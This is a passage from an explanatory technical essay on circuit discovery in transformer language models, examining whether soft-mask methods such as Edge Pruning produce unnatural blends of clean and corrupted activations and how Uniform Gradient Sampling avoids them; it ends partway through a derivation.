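# Are fractional blends of clean and corrupted activations meaningful model states?

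## How circuit selection creates fractional activations

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by working out its internal computation. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of internal connections, so a researcher studying how it completes one kind of sentence wants to ignore most of them. The finished circuit either includes or excludes each connection, but many methods include connections partially during the search, so the network runs on mixtures such as 70% of one internal value and 30% of another. Ordinary inputs may never put the model in such a state, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

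### Activations, circuits and faithfulness

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture used in nearly all language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. An activation is any vector that one of these components computes.

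The components combine by addition. Write $y_0$ for the vectors that enter the first layer and $y_j$ for the output of component $j$. Component $i$ then takes as its input the sum of everything before it:

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can separate it into its terms. The term $y_j$ in the input of component $i$ is $j$'s contribution to $i$, and this contribution is the edge from $j$ to $i$. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this work.

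A common test case is indirect-object identification. Given the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "John". A corrupted prompt changes as little as possible while calling for a different answer. For example, replacing the second "Mary" with "John" makes "Mary" the right continuation. Methods of corruption vary. Conmy and colleagues use sentences that contain three different names, so that neither of the first two is the better answer. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) swaps in the names from another example of the same template.

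Activation patching combines activations from runs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one activation with its corrupted counterpart, continues the forward pass, and measures how much the output changes. If the model still answers "John", the replaced activation carried little information relevant to the choice of name. The replacement could also be zeros or an average over many prompts, but Conmy and colleagues prefer the corrupted activation, citing Chan and colleagues' (2022) argument that zeros and averages push the model too far from activations it could actually have.

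A circuit is a subset of the edges. Researchers run it by patching every edge outside it with corrupted values. The circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the full model's, which is usually measured by logit difference or KL divergence. The logit difference is the raw score for one answer minus the raw score for another, here "John" minus "Mary". The KL divergence measures how much the circuit's probability distribution over next tokens differs from the full model's; it is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. For the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 Small, Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and a KL divergence of 0.44.

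The two measures can give different results, because a circuit may produce a larger logit difference in favour of "John" than the full model does. A search that maximises the logit difference will favour such circuits, and Conmy and colleagues got logit differences above 15 that way. They recommend the KL divergence partly for this reason, and later mask-training methods mostly use it too.

### Why the choice is relaxed

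If each edge is either in or out of a circuit, $n$ edges allow $2^n$ circuits. In *Gradient Descent Over Interpolated Activation Patches for Circuit Discovery*, a short, undated write-up, Taggart counts 9,504 edges in GPT-2 Small, including only those between attention heads. These edges allow $2^{9504}$ circuits, a number with 2,861 digits.

Nobody can test them all, so every method takes a shortcut. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and tests edges one at a time, deleting each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set amount. This is slow, and took over eleven hours when Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on 400 indirect-object examples. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, but the estimate is a linear approximation that ignores which other edges are present.

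A third way to select a circuit is relaxation. Each edge gets a mask $z$, where 1 keeps the edge and 0 removes it. If masks can only be 0 or 1, the possible circuits are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, with no gradient to follow between them. Relaxation lets each mask take any value from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks together gradually. Another advantage, according to Taggart, is that the gradients come from a network already partly reduced to the candidate circuit, which matters when the effect of one edge depends nonlinearly on another.

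The price is that the model now has to run somewhere inside the cube, and someone has to decide what it means for an edge to be 70% present. The usual answer is a weighted average:

$$\text{blend} = z \times \text{clean} + (1 - z) \times \text{corrupted}$$

Suppose a toy activation with two coordinates is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one. With $z = 0.7$, the blend is (0.7, 0.3). Its length is $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.76$, while both originals have length 1, and its direction differs from both. The distortion is fairly large here because the two original vectors are at right angles. The blend equals the clean activation plus $(1 - z)$ times the difference between corrupted and clean, so any coordinate on which the two activations agree stays unchanged, and the blend distorts less when they have more in common.

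### A forward pass in Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, applies this blend to every edge of the model. The model's own weights stay frozen and only the masks train. One training step goes like this:

1. Run the untouched model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component, $\tilde{y}_0, \tilde{y}_1, \tilde{y}_2$ and so on.
2. Draw a mask value $z_{ji}$ for every edge from $j$ to $i$.
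3. Start the clean prompt through the masked model. The first component takes $z_{01} y_0 + (1 - z_{01}) \tilde{y}_0$ as its input and computes $y_1$ from it.
4. Do the same for each later component, blending along every incoming edge and adding up the results:

$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i} \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]\right)$$

5. Compare the final output with the full model's output on the clean prompt by KL divergence, add a penalty for keeping too many edges, and adjust the masks along the gradient.

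In an ordinary transformer, each component adds its output to a running sum, and the separate outputs are not kept. This doesn't work when edges mix clean and corrupted outputs in different proportions. Suppose a component's clean and corrupted outputs are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two later components depend on it, one through an edge with $z = 0.7$ and the other through an edge with $z = 0.2$. The first needs (0.7, 0.3) and the second needs (0.2, 0.8), and a single sum can't provide both. Edge Pruning therefore keeps a list of all earlier outputs and mixes them separately at the input of each component. Bhaskar and colleagues call this a disentangled residual stream, and it requires a lot of memory.

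Component $j$ computes the "clean" value $y_j$ in step 4 from inputs that are already blends, so $y_j$ is not the activation that the unmodified model computes on the clean prompt. An edge with $z = 1$ can thus carry a vector that the clean prompt alone would never produce, and this mixing accumulates in later layers. The corrupted values contain no blending because they come from an unmodified run.

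Node masks, used alongside edge masks, also produce fractions. Bhaskar and colleagues added node masks because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. Each edge's mask is multiplied by the mask of the node it leaves, so an edge at 0.8 leaving a node at 0.7 has an effective mask of 0.56.

### The hard concrete distribution

Edge Pruning does not train the values of $z$ directly. It trains one parameter per mask, $\log \alpha$, which sets whether that mask tends to come out high or low, and draws $z$ at random at each step. The draws follow the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, designed to behave almost like a coin flip while still having a usable gradient. A draw takes four lines:

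1. $u \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$. This is the noise.
2. $s = \text{sigmoid}\left((\log u - \log(1 - u) + \log \alpha)/\beta\right)$. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the results crowd towards the two ends; Louizos and colleagues set it to 2/3 in their experiments.
3. $\bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1$. This stretches the range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1.
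4. $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$. This clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1 back to the nearer end.

The stretch makes exact zeros and ones possible. A sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so without the stretch every edge would be at least slightly present and slightly absent. With it, any $s$ below 1/12 becomes negative and is clipped to 0, and any $s$ above 11/12 exceeds 1 and is clipped to 1. For example, with $\log \alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, a noise value of 0.9 gives $s = 0.96$, which stretches to 1.06 and is clipped to 1. A noise value of 0.7 gives $s = 0.78$, which stretches to 0.84 and needs no clipping.

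At that setting, about a third of draws are exactly 0 or 1 and the rest are fractional. (At $\beta = 0.5$, which Louizos and colleagues use for their illustration, the split is roughly even.) Fractional draws become rarer as training moves $\log \alpha$ away from zero. At $\log \alpha = 3$, the mask is exactly 1 in 80% of draws and fractional in 19%.

The method needs fractional masks to train. Once a draw has clipped to 0 or 1, a small change in $\log \alpha$ leaves it there, so the gradient through that draw is zero. Louizos and colleagues mention this sparse gradient as a drawback of clipping. In circuit discovery, the faithfulness loss therefore gives a mask a nonzero gradient only in draws where the mask is fractional. Lowering the temperature makes fractional values rarer, and at zero temperature the mask is randomly either 0 or 1 and has no gradient. Other methods can train on strictly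 binary samples, but Louizos and colleagues decided against the ones they considered because the gradient estimates were noisy or biased.

Bhaskar and colleagues print the sigmoid line slightly differently from the original version, with $1/\beta = 2/3$ and with $\log \alpha$ outside the division. Taken literally, this would make only about 5% of draws exactly 0 or 1 at $\log \alpha = 0$, compared with a third in the original. It may be a notation error, but the difference is large enough to justify checking the code to see how fractional the search really is.

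Faithfulness alone would never remove anything, since the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. Louizos and colleagues add a penalty equal to the probability that each mask is nonzero, which has a simple closed form:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

A draw of 0.3 counts as much towards this penalty as a draw of 1, so the penalty does not directly favour whole edges over partial ones. Edge Pruning instead uses the penalty $\lambda_1 (t - r) + \lambda_2 (t - r)^2$, where $t$ is the target share of edges to remove and $r$ is the current share. Training also adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep pushing $r$ towards $t$. On GPT-2 Small, the target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Its final value can be above 1, which no circuit can reach. Bhaskar and colleagues set it this high because they found that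 runs settle slightly below the target.

After training, a threshold turns every mask into 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues give 0.5 as an example, but their implementation searches for the threshold that keeps a share of mask entries equal to the average mask value. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so a mask of 0.4 can put an edge inside the circuit in one run and outside it in another. If every mask had ended at exactly 0 or 1, any threshold between them would have given the same circuit. The procedure works well by the usual measures. On GPT-2, the rounded circuits are as faithful as those found by earlier methods and have less than half as many edges.

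### Where the blend came from

The hard concrete distribution predates automated circuit discovery. Louizos and colleagues used it to shrink neural networks by removing weights during training. They multiplied each weight by a mask and trained the masks and weights together. Their formula for the finished network can leave a mask at 0.7, which was harmless in this setting because 0.7 times a weight is just another weight.

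In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied the masks to a frozen model. To test whether BERT, an early language model from Google, already encodes properties such as parts of speech, they searched for a subset of its existing weights that could do the tagging. A fractional mask still scaled a weight towards zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the method the same way, with a threshold that makes the masks binary at inference.

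In 2023, Conmy and colleagues changed the endpoint from zero to the corrupted activation. They wanted to compare ACDC, which patches with corrupted activations, fairly with a baseline, the method of Cao and colleagues. To do this, they moved that method's mask from weights to activations and let it interpolate between clean and corrupted values. In the toy example, scaling towards zero turns (1, 0) into (0.7, 0), which is shorter but points the same way, while their version gives (0.7, 0.3), which points in a different direction. They intended the final masks to be binary.

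Taggart's write-up uses the same interpolation, with a separate coefficient for each edge between heads. The method recovered part of the indirect-object circuit along with some false positives, and Taggart calls its performance "not competitive". Edge Pruning made edge-level blending practical in 2024. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that corrupted replacements keep the summed activations within the model's normal range, but their argument is about edges removed outright. They justify intermediate values by saying that gradient-based optimization needs them.

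*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, December 2025) still uses the blend, but masks nodes instead of edges. The nodes range from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons, and the method has 55,465 trainable parameters for GPT-2 Small. It runs two streams side by side. The corrupted stream is an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. In the other stream, the method sets each node's value to $m \times \text{clean} + (1 - m) \times \text{corrupted}$, with $m$ drawn from the hard concrete distribution, and passes the result to the next layer. Haider and colleagues call this the clean stream, but after the first fractional mask it contains earlier blends, as in Edge Pruning.

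Since each node has one mask, every later component gets the same blend of the node's output. The model can therefore go back to a single running sum, which takes less memory than storing a list of outputs. Haider and colleagues report peak memory of about 6 GB, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning.

Their rounding rule also differs. It keeps a node when $\log \alpha$ exceeds $\beta \log(0.1/1.1)$, about −1.58 at their settings, where the mask has a 50% chance of being zero. A node with $\log \alpha = -1.5$ is therefore kept, and rounding raises its mask from a median of about 0.01 to 1.

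### What a fractional activation leaves open

Whether a blend such as (0.7, 0.3) is a natural state depends on whether some ordinary prompt makes the model produce an activation close to it at that point in the network. A binary circuit also mixes activations. It adds clean terms from some components to corrupted terms from others, and perhaps no single prompt yields that sum.

Even if blends are unnatural, they may not harm the search. Bhaskar and colleagues and Haider and colleagues both present binary circuits as their result and use blends only to find them. A search that passes through unnatural states can still end at the right circuit, but it can also go wrong if the gradients in those states favour components that the model does not use on real inputs.

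Rounding the masks could also fail, even if every blend were natural. Training lowers the KL divergence of a network whose masks have values like 0.84 and 0.3. Thresholding then changes these values to 1 and 0 across thousands of edges at once, with no further training.

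## The case that blends are states the model never enters

The claim that a blend is not a natural state is almost trivially true if taken literally. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a network's reachable activation space as the set of activations, across all layers at once, that some input produces. GPT-2 has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so its reachable space is a finite set of points, and a weighted average of two of them will almost never equal a third. The important question is how far the blend is from natural activations.

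### Cutting across a curve

Suppose the natural activations at some point in the network lie on a circle of radius 1, with the clean activation at (1, 0) and the corrupted one at (0, 1). The even blend is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so it is not on the circle. A straight line between two points of a curved set leaves the set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point against replacing activations with averages, because the mean of the points on a circle lies at its centre.

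Normalization only partly repairs a blend. Before each component uses the residual stream, GPT-2 rescales it to a standard length. At length 1, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.71, 0.71), which is back on the circle but points 45 degrees away from both originals. If natural activations fill the whole circle, some other prompt produces this vector, and the blend represents a third input that nobody chose. If they occupy only two short arcs, around the clean and the corrupted activation, no prompt produces it. Normalization also rescales the sum of all contributions together, so a single contribution that blending has shortened to 0.71 stays short relative to the others.

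There is good evidence that some natural activations lie along curves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each answer. The seven averages lie in calendar order around a loop. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages lie along open curves. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts through the inside of the loop, and activations on that line produce outputs less like the model's ordinary answers than activations along the curve do. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes similar curvature in activations that encode the mean and spread of a normal distribution.

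These lines join averages for quite different answers, and they replace the whole state at one layer. Circuit discovery instead blends two runs on nearly identical prompts, one contribution at a time, and how far a blend falls from the curve depends heavily on the distance between the runs. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ falls short of the circle by $1 - \cos(\theta/2)$, which is 29% at 90 degrees but only 1.5% at 20 degrees. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which is about steering a model between personas, notes that in the limiting case, where the set of activations is locally flat, the straight and curved paths coincide. So the geometric argument is strongest for components whose activations change a lot between the two prompts, and those are the components most likely to belong to the circuit.

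### A unit that responds only in between

Distance alone would not matter if the rest of the network behaved sensibly along the line. It need not. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. Let $t$ be the corrupted share of a blend, $1 - z$, and suppose later layers compute

$$g(t) = \text{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$$

On the clean activation, $t = 0$ and $g = 0$. On the corrupted activation, $t = 1$ and $g = 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. At the midpoint, $t = 0.5$ and $g = 0.5$. If real text only produces values of $t$ near 0 and 1, training has never tested the network's response at 0.5, so nothing has removed this bump in $g$.

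Suppose the bump raises the score of the right answer. At $z = 0.7$, a signal of 0.3 already lowers the faithfulness loss, and the gradient pushes the mask towards 0.5 from either side. Rounding the mask to 0 or 1 then removes the signal. In Edge Pruning, some sampled mask values are exactly 0 or 1, where the bump is absent. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) is more vulnerable to this problem because it sets its masks with a plain, unclipped sigmoid, so every component runs on a blend, and it optimizes the soft circuit for faithfulness.

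The example needs two ReLUs and a subtraction because, along a straight line, the output of a single ReLU never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends. A ReLU that is off for both the clean and the corrupted activation is therefore off for every blend of them. The same holds when many edges feed the unit, each with its own mask, because for fixed clean and corrupted values the unit's output is largest at some setting where every mask is 0 or 1. So at the first place where mixing happens, fractions can't switch on a ReLU that every binary mask leaves off. Strange responses to fractions have to come from combinations of units further downstream. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to GPT-2, which normalizes its inputs and uses a smoothed version of the ReLU.

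### Proof and measurement of divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the fullest treatment of interventions that push a model away from its natural activations. They call this departure "divergence" and begin by proving that one common kind of patching must cause it.

Suppose a class of activations fills a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$, and $c + u$ and $c + v$ are two of its members. A patched activation that takes its first coordinate from $c + u$ and its second from $c + v$ lies at $c + (u_1, v_2)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$ from the centre. If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, this distance is $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which is 41% further out than the furthest natural member of the class.

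More generally, for a set of activations of almost any shape, swapping coordinates between members can produce an activation outside the set. If a set contains every activation that such swaps can produce, it must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, because any combination can be built by swapping in one coordinate at a time without leaving the set. The only convex sets (those that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points) with this property are boxes aligned with the axes. For a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, some swap produces an activation outside the set.

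This proof, though, counts against swaps rather than fractional masks. The disc is solid, so a straight blend of two points inside it stays inside. The all-or-nothing swap leaves the disc, but the midpoint of the same two points is only $0.71\,r$ from the centre. A geometric argument against blends would need natural activations to form a hollow or curved shape, as in the weekday loop.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three interventions on real language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds to an activation the difference between the average activations of two conditions. The second replaces each activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. They ran these two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third, Boundless DAS, on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. Their main measure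 was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. In all three cases, the distance between intervened and natural activations exceeded a baseline that compared natural activations with each other. Grant and colleagues add that this does not make the methods invalid.

Boundless DAS comes closest to a trained soft mask. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, designed it to find where a model stores a variable, such as whether a price is above a lower limit. It learns a rotation of the activation and swaps a block of the rotated coordinates between two inputs. It also learns how big the block should be, by giving coordinate $k$ the mask

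$$M_k = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right) \times \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the trainable ends of the block. For a wide block, coordinates well inside it get a mask near 1 and those well outside get a mask near 0. Around each end, roughly $4.4\,\beta$ coordinates have masks between 0.1 and 0.9 and run on true blends. Wu and colleagues lower $\beta$ during training, which narrows this band, and round the masks to 0 or 1 for evaluation.

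Grant and colleagues describe the intervention with a binary selection matrix, so their account covers whole swaps rather than fractional blends. The intervention also alters one vector at a time, while Edge Pruning blends thousands of edges at once. None of Grant and colleagues' three tests uses a soft mask trained to find a circuit.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. If a weight matrix $W$ sends a vector $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and adding $v$ changes nothing downstream. They extend this to any function $\psi$, calling a change $v$ behaviourally null if $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for all the activations $x$ under study. For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of one variable, whose size normally rises and falls with a second variable. Patching can combine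 a high value of one with a low value of the other. No input has ever produced that pair, but the output stays the same because the sign is unchanged.

Divergence is pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, a unit or group of units that natural inputs leave inactive, and the pathway then affects behaviour. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a four-coordinate activation $h$ and three units:

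$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is their sum, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
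| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the two class-A activations | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the average difference to case 1 of class B flips the decision to A. But the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is off for every natural activation of either class. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a false claim about how the model recognises class A.

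Grant and colleagues show that the flip disappears if they project the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. The projected point is the midpoint in the last row. Both natural class-A activations score above 0, but the midpoint scores exactly 0 because it only just fails to turn on the unit that each of them relies on. So a blend can go wrong by turning off natural pathways as well as by turning on hidden ones. The convex hull is also a doubtful definition of safety, since it includes all such blends by definition.

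A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the patched activation still gives class A when a context variable is below 0.75, but gives a third class when it is above 0.75. In a natural state, the same variable could not cause that prediction at any value below 1. Testing the patch only in contexts where the variable is below 0.75 would miss the problem.

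Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the final layer is harmless to a claim about outputs, but it may invalidate a claim about a middle layer. They offer no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from natural activations at the patched site does not reliably identify interventions that succeed through a hidden pathway.

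### Training interventions to stay closer

Their partial remedy is a counterfactual latent loss, an extra penalty that pulls the intervened activation $\hat{h}$ towards a natural target. To make the target $h_{CL}$, they average natural activations from inputs that really have the variable values the intervention is supposed to install. The penalty combines squared distance with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

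$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

Adding the loss to Boundless DAS with a small weight lowered the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that acts only on the dimensions carrying the variables, in a small network with ten artificial classes. Compared with training on behaviour alone, training on this version cut the distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence did worse on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

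It is hard to see how to give a soft mask the same treatment. For an intervention meant to turn "Tuesday" into "Friday", researchers can use natural inputs about Friday as the target. An edge that is 70% present does not correspond to any value of any variable, so there are no inputs to average. This is perhaps the argument on this side that is most specific to fractions, since a full swap at least has an intended meaning that a researcher can compare with real cases.

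### Binary masks mix runs too

The obvious reply is that rounding does not restore a natural state. Bhaskar and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, for their view that corrupted replacements keep the sums normal, but Zhang and Nanda's argument is narrower. They compare corrupting a prompt by swapping in a similar word with corrupting it by adding random noise to the word's vector. The swapped prompt is an ordinary prompt, so its activations are ordinary too. This does not show that, in general, a sum is ordinary when it mixes terms from that run with terms from another.

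One of Zhang and Nanda's experiments lends some support to Bhaskar and colleagues. On clean indirect-object prompts, the heads that copy the answer give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a swapped-name prompt and restored the clean outputs of the heads that direct this attention. In the resulting binary mixture of two runs, the copying heads' attention pattern returned almost to normal. The logit difference recovered to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery, compared with only 0.49 when they made the same repair after noise corruption. At least one binary mixture therefore behaves much like a natural run, although this does not prove that its activations are typical.

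*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes patching one component as a parallelogram. Two opposite corners are natural runs, in which the component and everything that bypasses it are either both clean or both corrupted. At the other two corners, one is clean and the other corrupted, and there may be no prompt that produces either state. If the contributions to the output simply added up, putting the corrupted value into the clean run would rank the attention heads the same way as putting the clean value into the corrupted run. On the indirect-object task, the rank correlation between the two procedures was 0.92 when the corruption swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it brought in three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the latter figure fell to 0.15. Every mask in these experiments is 0 or 1, so they don't test fractional blends directly.

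Fractional blends can produce the same sum of activations as keeping or removing whole components. Suppose two components each contribute (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, so the natural sums are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Keeping the first component's clean activation and replacing the second's with its corrupted one gives (1, 1), and so does blending both at 0.5. A later component that receives the sum can't respond differently to the two cases, so if (1, 1) is an impossible state for a soft mask, it is also impossible for a circuit.

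Fractional blends also alter the individual terms in a component's input. In a binary circuit, every removed edge carries a vector that the corrupted run produced. In a soft mask, an edge may carry a blend such as (0.5, 0.5), which perhaps no run produces. This matters most when one term dominates the input, because few other terms obscure the difference. In large sums, blending within terms is harder to distinguish from mixing whole clean and corrupted terms, and the objection that blends are artificial then applies to circuits generally.

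### The measurement that is missing

No published work seems to have measured how far a trained soft mask takes a model from its natural activations. The experiment would be fairly cheap:

1. Choose several points in the network, such as the inputs to each layer at the last token, and collect natural activations there from many prompts of the same task. Leave out the clean and corrupted prompts under test.
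2. Set every mask to the same $z$ and move it from 0 to 1, recording the distance from the natural activations at each step. Both ends are natural runs, so any extra distance comes from mixing.
3. At each $z$, build binary mixtures for comparison by keeping each edge whole with probability $z$ and removing it otherwise.
4. Repeat the comparison with the masks from a real search, at several stages of training, using each edge's own mask value as its probability.

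The comparison in step 3 is natural because, before earlier mixing has altered the clean values, the average of the binary sums is exactly the blended sum. But blends look better on crude measures simply because they are averages. For any fixed natural activation, the average squared distance to the binary mixtures equals the squared distance to the blend plus the spread of the mixtures. Grant and colleagues' local linear reconstruction error, which tries to rebuild an activation as a weighted combination of nearby natural ones, would also score blends too favourably, for a related reason. Their local PCA distance is more suitable. It fits a flat patch to neighbouring natural activations and measures how far the new activation lies off it.

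If blends are more unnatural than binary mixtures at the same $z$, especially at the masks that occur during training, then the fractional values are themselves a problem. If the two curves largely overlap, most of the unnaturalness would remain even with binary masks.

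## The case that blends are only a means of finding a binary circuit

If someone ran that experiment and found blends to be much less natural than binary mixtures, many researchers who train soft masks could accept the result without changing their methods. They interpret only the final binary circuit, so in their view a blend doesn't have to be meaningful as long as its gradients lead to a good circuit. For a single edge, a short calculation shows how this can happen, however strangely the network behaves at intermediate values.

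### Averaging the gradient along one edge

Hold every other mask fixed at 0 or 1, and let $L(z)$ be the loss when the one remaining edge has mask $z$. The search needs to know $L(1) - L(0)$, the change in loss from keeping the edge instead of removing it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\int_0^1 L'(z)\,dz = L(1) - L(0)$$

The left-hand side is the average gradient over all masks from 0 to 1, so a search that takes the gradient at a uniformly random $z$ gets the right-hand side on average. This holds however the loss rises and falls between 0 and 1, as long as it has no jumps, because any rise that is later reversed cancels out of the average.

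For the earlier bump made from two ReLUs, the score has a slope of 1 on the first half of the path from $z = 0$ to $z = 1$ and −1 on the second, so the average slope is 0. This average is correct because keeping the edge whole and removing it give the same score. A search that uses this average is not misled by the blends, while one that follows the gradient at its current $z$ gets stuck at the midpoint, even though both run the network on the same unnatural blends.

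### Blending edges and sampling circuits

A mask of 0.6 can mean that an edge carries 60% of its clean activation. It can also mean that the edge is fully present in 60% of randomly drawn circuits and absent from the rest. These are different quantities whenever edges interact. Suppose two edges feed a unit with

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$$

With both masks at 0.6, a single run on blended values outputs 0.2. A binary circuit outputs 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise. Both are present in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of sampled circuits, so the average output is 0.36. Rounding both masks up gives a circuit that outputs 1.

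| Both masks at | Blended run | Average over sampled circuits | Rounded circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 |

The gradients differ too. With both masks at 0.4, the unit is off in the blended run, so a small change to either mask has no effect and gives the search no signal. The average over circuits still rises at a rate of 0.4 as the first edge becomes more likely, because the second edge is present in 40% of the circuits.

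Another advantage of averaging over circuits is that, with the other probabilities fixed, the average loss is linear in each edge's probability. A probability of 0.7 therefore can't give a lower loss than both keeping and removing the edge, whereas a blend at 0.7 can if the network works best with that edge at 70% strength.

### Deriving Uniform Gradient Sampling

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces a search method based on this distinction, called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). The paper is mainly about optimal ablation, which replaces a removed activation with a constant trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

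They considered training the blend coefficients directly but decided against it because edges would probably settle at whatever magnitude minimizes the loss. Suppose one edge has coefficient $z$ and loss $(z - 0.7)^2$. Gradient descent stops at $z = 0.7$, and adding a sparsity penalty of $0.2z$ only moves the stopping point to 0.6. Neither value determines whether to keep the edge, but comparing the two endpoints does. Removing the edge ($z = 0$) gives a loss of 0.49, while keeping it ($z = 1$) gives 0.09 plus a penalty of 0.2, so it should stay.

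Li and Janson therefore optimise inclusion probabilities. Let $\theta_k$ be the probability that edge $k$ is in the circuit, and let $C$ be a binary circuit drawn by including each edge independently with its own probability. Their objective is the average loss over prompts and circuits:

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,C \sim \theta}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, C)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ combines the KL divergence from the full model with a sparsity penalty. No circuit in this objective contains a fractional edge. Its gradient is the average effect of adding edge $k$ to a random circuit:

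$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_k} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,C \sim \theta}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, C \cup \{k\}) - \mathcal{L}(x, C \setminus \{k\})\right]$$

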